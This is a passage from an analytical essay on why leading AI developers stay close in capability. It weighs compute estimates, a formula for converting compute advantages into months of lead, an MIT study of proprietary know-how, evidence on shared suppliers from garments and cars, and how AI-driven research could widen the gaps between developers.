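The true gap is the public gap plus however much longer the leader holds its models back than the follower does. If Anthropic led by three weeks in public, but had kept its best model private for four months while OpenAI kept its own private for one, Anthropic's true lead would be almost four months. If both had waited equally long, the public gap would be about right. Outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited.

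### Similar results from different chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025, on owned or rented chips. It measures compute in multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The chip information comes mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Chips |
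|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's whole fleet is about 75% TPUs and 25% Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | About half Trainium2, the rest Nvidia and TPUs |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's whole fleet is about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD |
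| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Nvidia |

The three developers that have traded the lead since 2023 each rely on a different mix of chips. Nvidia's chips can't fully explain why the three are close, since Google trains its models on its own chips and Anthropic gets only part of its computing from Nvidia's. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and in April 2026 it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

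The chips themselves are fairly similar, though. Epoch estimates that a megawatt of power supports about 945 H100 equivalents with Nvidia's recent mix of chips, 1,009 with Google's TPUs and 754 with Trainium2. The choice of chip therefore changed a developer's computing power per megawatt by perhaps a quarter, which is small next to the differences in how many megawatts each developer had. If a shared supplier explains the similarity, it is more likely to be TSMC, which makes all three, than any chip designer.

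Some of the estimates are weak. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, but the figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors. Spending suggests a wider gap, since Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic may have spent less because it used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. For DeepMind, Epoch had to guess the lab's share of Google's computing, which it put at about 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%.

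### What an advantage in compute is worth in time

The formula for the Chinese lag, 12 × ln(r) / ln(g), applies to any two developers. If compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), having twice the compute (r = 2) gives a developer a lead of six months. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip. If these gains raise g to 12, the lead shrinks to a little over three months.

OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. This covers everything OpenAI uses, including the chips that serve customers, so training runs may have grown at a different rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in roughly 19 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying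 the two annual rates, 4.1 × 3.5, gives a g of about 14.

| Developer | Compute relative to OpenAI | Predicted lag, g = 4.1 | Predicted lag, g = 14 | Lag in the ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months | 3.9 months |
| Anthropic | 68% | 3.2 months | 1.7 months | 0.7 months ahead |
| Meta | 57% | 4.8 months | 2.5 months | 5.6 months |
| SpaceX | 35% | 8.9 months | 4.7 months | 4.8 months |

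The formula correctly predicts that differences in compute of up to threefold produce lags of months, not years, and that the two developers with the least compute would be well behind OpenAI. But it gets the order of the leaders wrong, because Anthropic did better than its compute would suggest and Google did worse. Uncertainty about DeepMind's share could account for Google's result. With g at 4.1, the formula predicts that DeepMind would trail OpenAI by almost five months at the low end of Epoch's range and lead it by three at the high end.

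The value of g is also uncertain. In the data Mertens and colleagues used, all of the shared progress came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. Their estimate for the third period is no higher than for the second. An estimate based only on the later data would leave out algorithms and stay near 4.1.

Individual models can fall far from the formula's prediction. Epoch AI lists speculative estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for training Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which came out a month later. By the formula, 7.6 times the compute should have put xAI about 17 months ahead, but Grok 4 scored three points lower than GPT-5.

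New methods can raise scores suddenly. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the top score jumped by 6.6 points, more than the 6 points it had been gaining each year. Nobody could have predicted that jump or its date from an advantage in compute.

Developers also use some of their compute to serve customers rather than to improve their models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, while Anthropic devoted more than half of its compute spending to research and training. If Anthropic's share was 60%, OpenAI had about 1.2 times as much compute as Anthropic for research, compared with 1.5 times as much overall. At 4.1-fold annual growth, this reduces the predicted lag from 3.2 months to 1.7.

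The lag between developers, measured in months, also depends on how fast they are all growing. If growth in compute slowed to 50% a year and algorithms stopped improving, a developer with twice its rival's compute would be 20 months ahead instead of six. The lags between the leaders could then lengthen even if suppliers treated them as before. The speed of the buildout may explain some of the closeness of recent years.

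### How much is private know-how?

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to separate compute from what they call "secret sauce", the methods and data that only one developer has. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

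ln(y / (1 − y)) = b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is its compute. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term captures each developer's secret sauce. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

The estimated value of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing a developer's term by b and raising 10 to that power converts the developer's skill into an equivalent multiple of compute. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, mostly in small models, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently.

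At the frontier, compute mattered most. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. On the equation's scale, the difference between them breaks down as follows.

| Source of the difference | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
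| Developer's know-how | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. If so, how many chips suppliers deliver to each developer matters a great deal.

The 80% to 90% figure, however, compares the best model of 2023 with the best of early 2025. Compute grew far more over that time than it ever differed between two leading developers, so the figure doesn't explain why rivals are close. The 122 models made by major companies are better evidence of differences among developers. Compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in their scores. Another 36% is unrelated to compute, date or developer, so it comes from individual models. The same company could train two models whose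 efficiency differed by a factor of 40.

The study also provides little evidence about the leading companies. Its estimates imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about 9 times, but neither result is statistically significant. OpenAI's figure ranges from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the compute behind their models, so the study uses outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Leaving those models out didn't change the main result, but it also removed most of the frontier models.

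A more serious limitation is that the study excludes reasoning models, because it has no data on the compute they use for reasoning when they answer a question. Every model that has led the ECI since September 2024 is a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had left out, including o1, compute still mattered most at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. On a test of difficult math, know-how also mattered somewhat more.

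The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15%, which is below the frontier, fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and private know-how contributed about equally to the fall. A company with few chips can so match last year's abilities with little compute, but matching this year's is much harder.

### Shirts and cars

Evidence from older industries suggests that one buyer's growth can help another through a supplier they share. In *Local Intermediate Inputs and the Shared Supplier Spillovers of Foreign Direct Investment* (2014), the World Bank economist Hiau Looi Kee studied garment makers in Bangladesh. A change in European Union trade policy caused some foreign-owned factories to expand, and Bangladeshi firms that bought from the same local suppliers then did better. Because the policy change came from outside Bangladesh, earlier improvement among the local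 firms doesn't explain the foreign factories' expansion.

Kee credits shared suppliers with a quarter of the growth in the domestic firms' product range between 1999 and 2003, and a third of their productivity gains.

This is close to what happens when a leading AI developer's orders help pay for a better Nvidia chip that its rivals can also buy. But Kee's result concerns whether firms improve, not whether the gap between them narrows. If a foreign factory becomes 10% more productive and its Bangladeshi neighbor 4%, the supplier has helped both, but the gap has grown. Cloth and button suppliers can also expand fairly quickly, but when chips are short, a developer that doubles its order may delay its rival's delivery, at least until TSMC builds another factory.

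Sharing a supplier doesn't guarantee equal quality. The management scholars Jeffrey Dyer and Nile Hatch found that parts makers serving both Toyota and American carmakers did better work for Toyota, which had shared more of its knowledge with them. Anthropic's work with Amazon on Trainium, or a visit from Nvidia's engineers, could give one developer a similar advantage.

### Other reasons rivals stay close

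Knowledge also spreads between developers without passing through a supplier. Researchers change jobs, and companies publish papers. A developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is known as distillation. Several teams may also have the same idea at about the same time, because they read the same literature and face the same problems.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-mini in September 2024 without explaining its training method in detail, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Three rivals still beat its score within four to seven months: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Shared hardware made the work possible but can't explain why all three succeeded so soon, since they used different chips and DeepSeek couldn't legally buy the best ones. Simple distillation is also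 an unlikely explanation, because the rivals couldn't see the reasoning they would have needed to copy. The remaining explanations are hiring, hints from what OpenAI did disclose, and parallel work that had begun earlier.

Meta's recent history shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In April 2025 its best model was about 12 points, or ten months, behind the leader. Meta then hired heavily and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. It also promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and bought a great many chips. A year later it was 6 points, or five months, behind. This improvement would be strong evidence for the importance of staff if Meta had not also added so much computing power.

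Better data could separate the explanations, though companies hold nearly all of it.

| If the main reason is | We should see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | Developers slip when their chips arrive late and recover after delivery | Delivery dates for each developer |
| Staff moves | A method appears first at companies that hired from its inventor | Dated job changes, by specialty |
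| Publication | Published methods spread much faster than secret ones | Date of first use at each company |
| Distillation | Followers come close but seldom pass the leader, and slip when it blocks them | Query logs, and scores before and after a block |
| Parallel discovery | Rivals were working on a method before anything leaked | Dated internal research records |

Distillation alone can't explain nine changes of leader, because copying a model's answers is a poor way to overtake that model. Distillation may explain more about developers further back.

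The best test of suppliers' influence would be late deliveries whose cause had nothing to do with the developer, such as a fire at a substrate factory. A delay caused by the developer running out of money would not work, because the lack of money could also slow its research. Even complete records would offer few cases to study. Five developers over three years give 60 quarterly observations, and compute, hiring and spending nearly always rose together, so their effects would be hard to separate.

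### If AI does the research

Until recently, every leading developer depended on a few hundred or a few thousand researchers, and hardware could not replace them. That limited how much a developer gained from more chips. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with more compute can also run more of these systems and increase its research capacity.

Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments:

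output = √(researchers × compute)

OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. With equally large and talented human staffs, it would do 1.21 times as much research. If AI did all the research, and each company could run AI researchers in proportion to its chips, the ratio would rise to 1.46. The actual ratios depend on how well researchers can substitute for experiments, which nobody knows. But unequal compute would matter more if AI did the research, and a developer with better AI researchers would gain a further advantage that its rivals couldn't buy from a supplier.

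Faster research would also shorten the lead in time without reducing the gap in capability. If algorithms and hardware together improved 100-fold a year, twice the compute would give a lead of only 1.8 months, but the capability gap would be the same as with a six-month lead at fourfold growth. A rival two months behind could therefore be much further behind in capability than a rival two months behind today. The formula also assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader kept its discoveries private and improved 20-fold a year while the follower improved 15-fold, the ratio between them would grow by a third every year, even if suppliers gave both the same number of new chips.

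A developer could also shift chips to research from other work. OpenAI could almost double its research compute by turning away its customers, if it could do without the revenue. The leading developers have less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and it estimates that about 16 million are in operation worldwide. If OpenAI could raise its share of that total from 11% to 40% while Anthropic's stayed the same, it would have more than five times Anthropic's compute. But it would have to outbid many other users, and cloud companies would have to agree to sell it that much.
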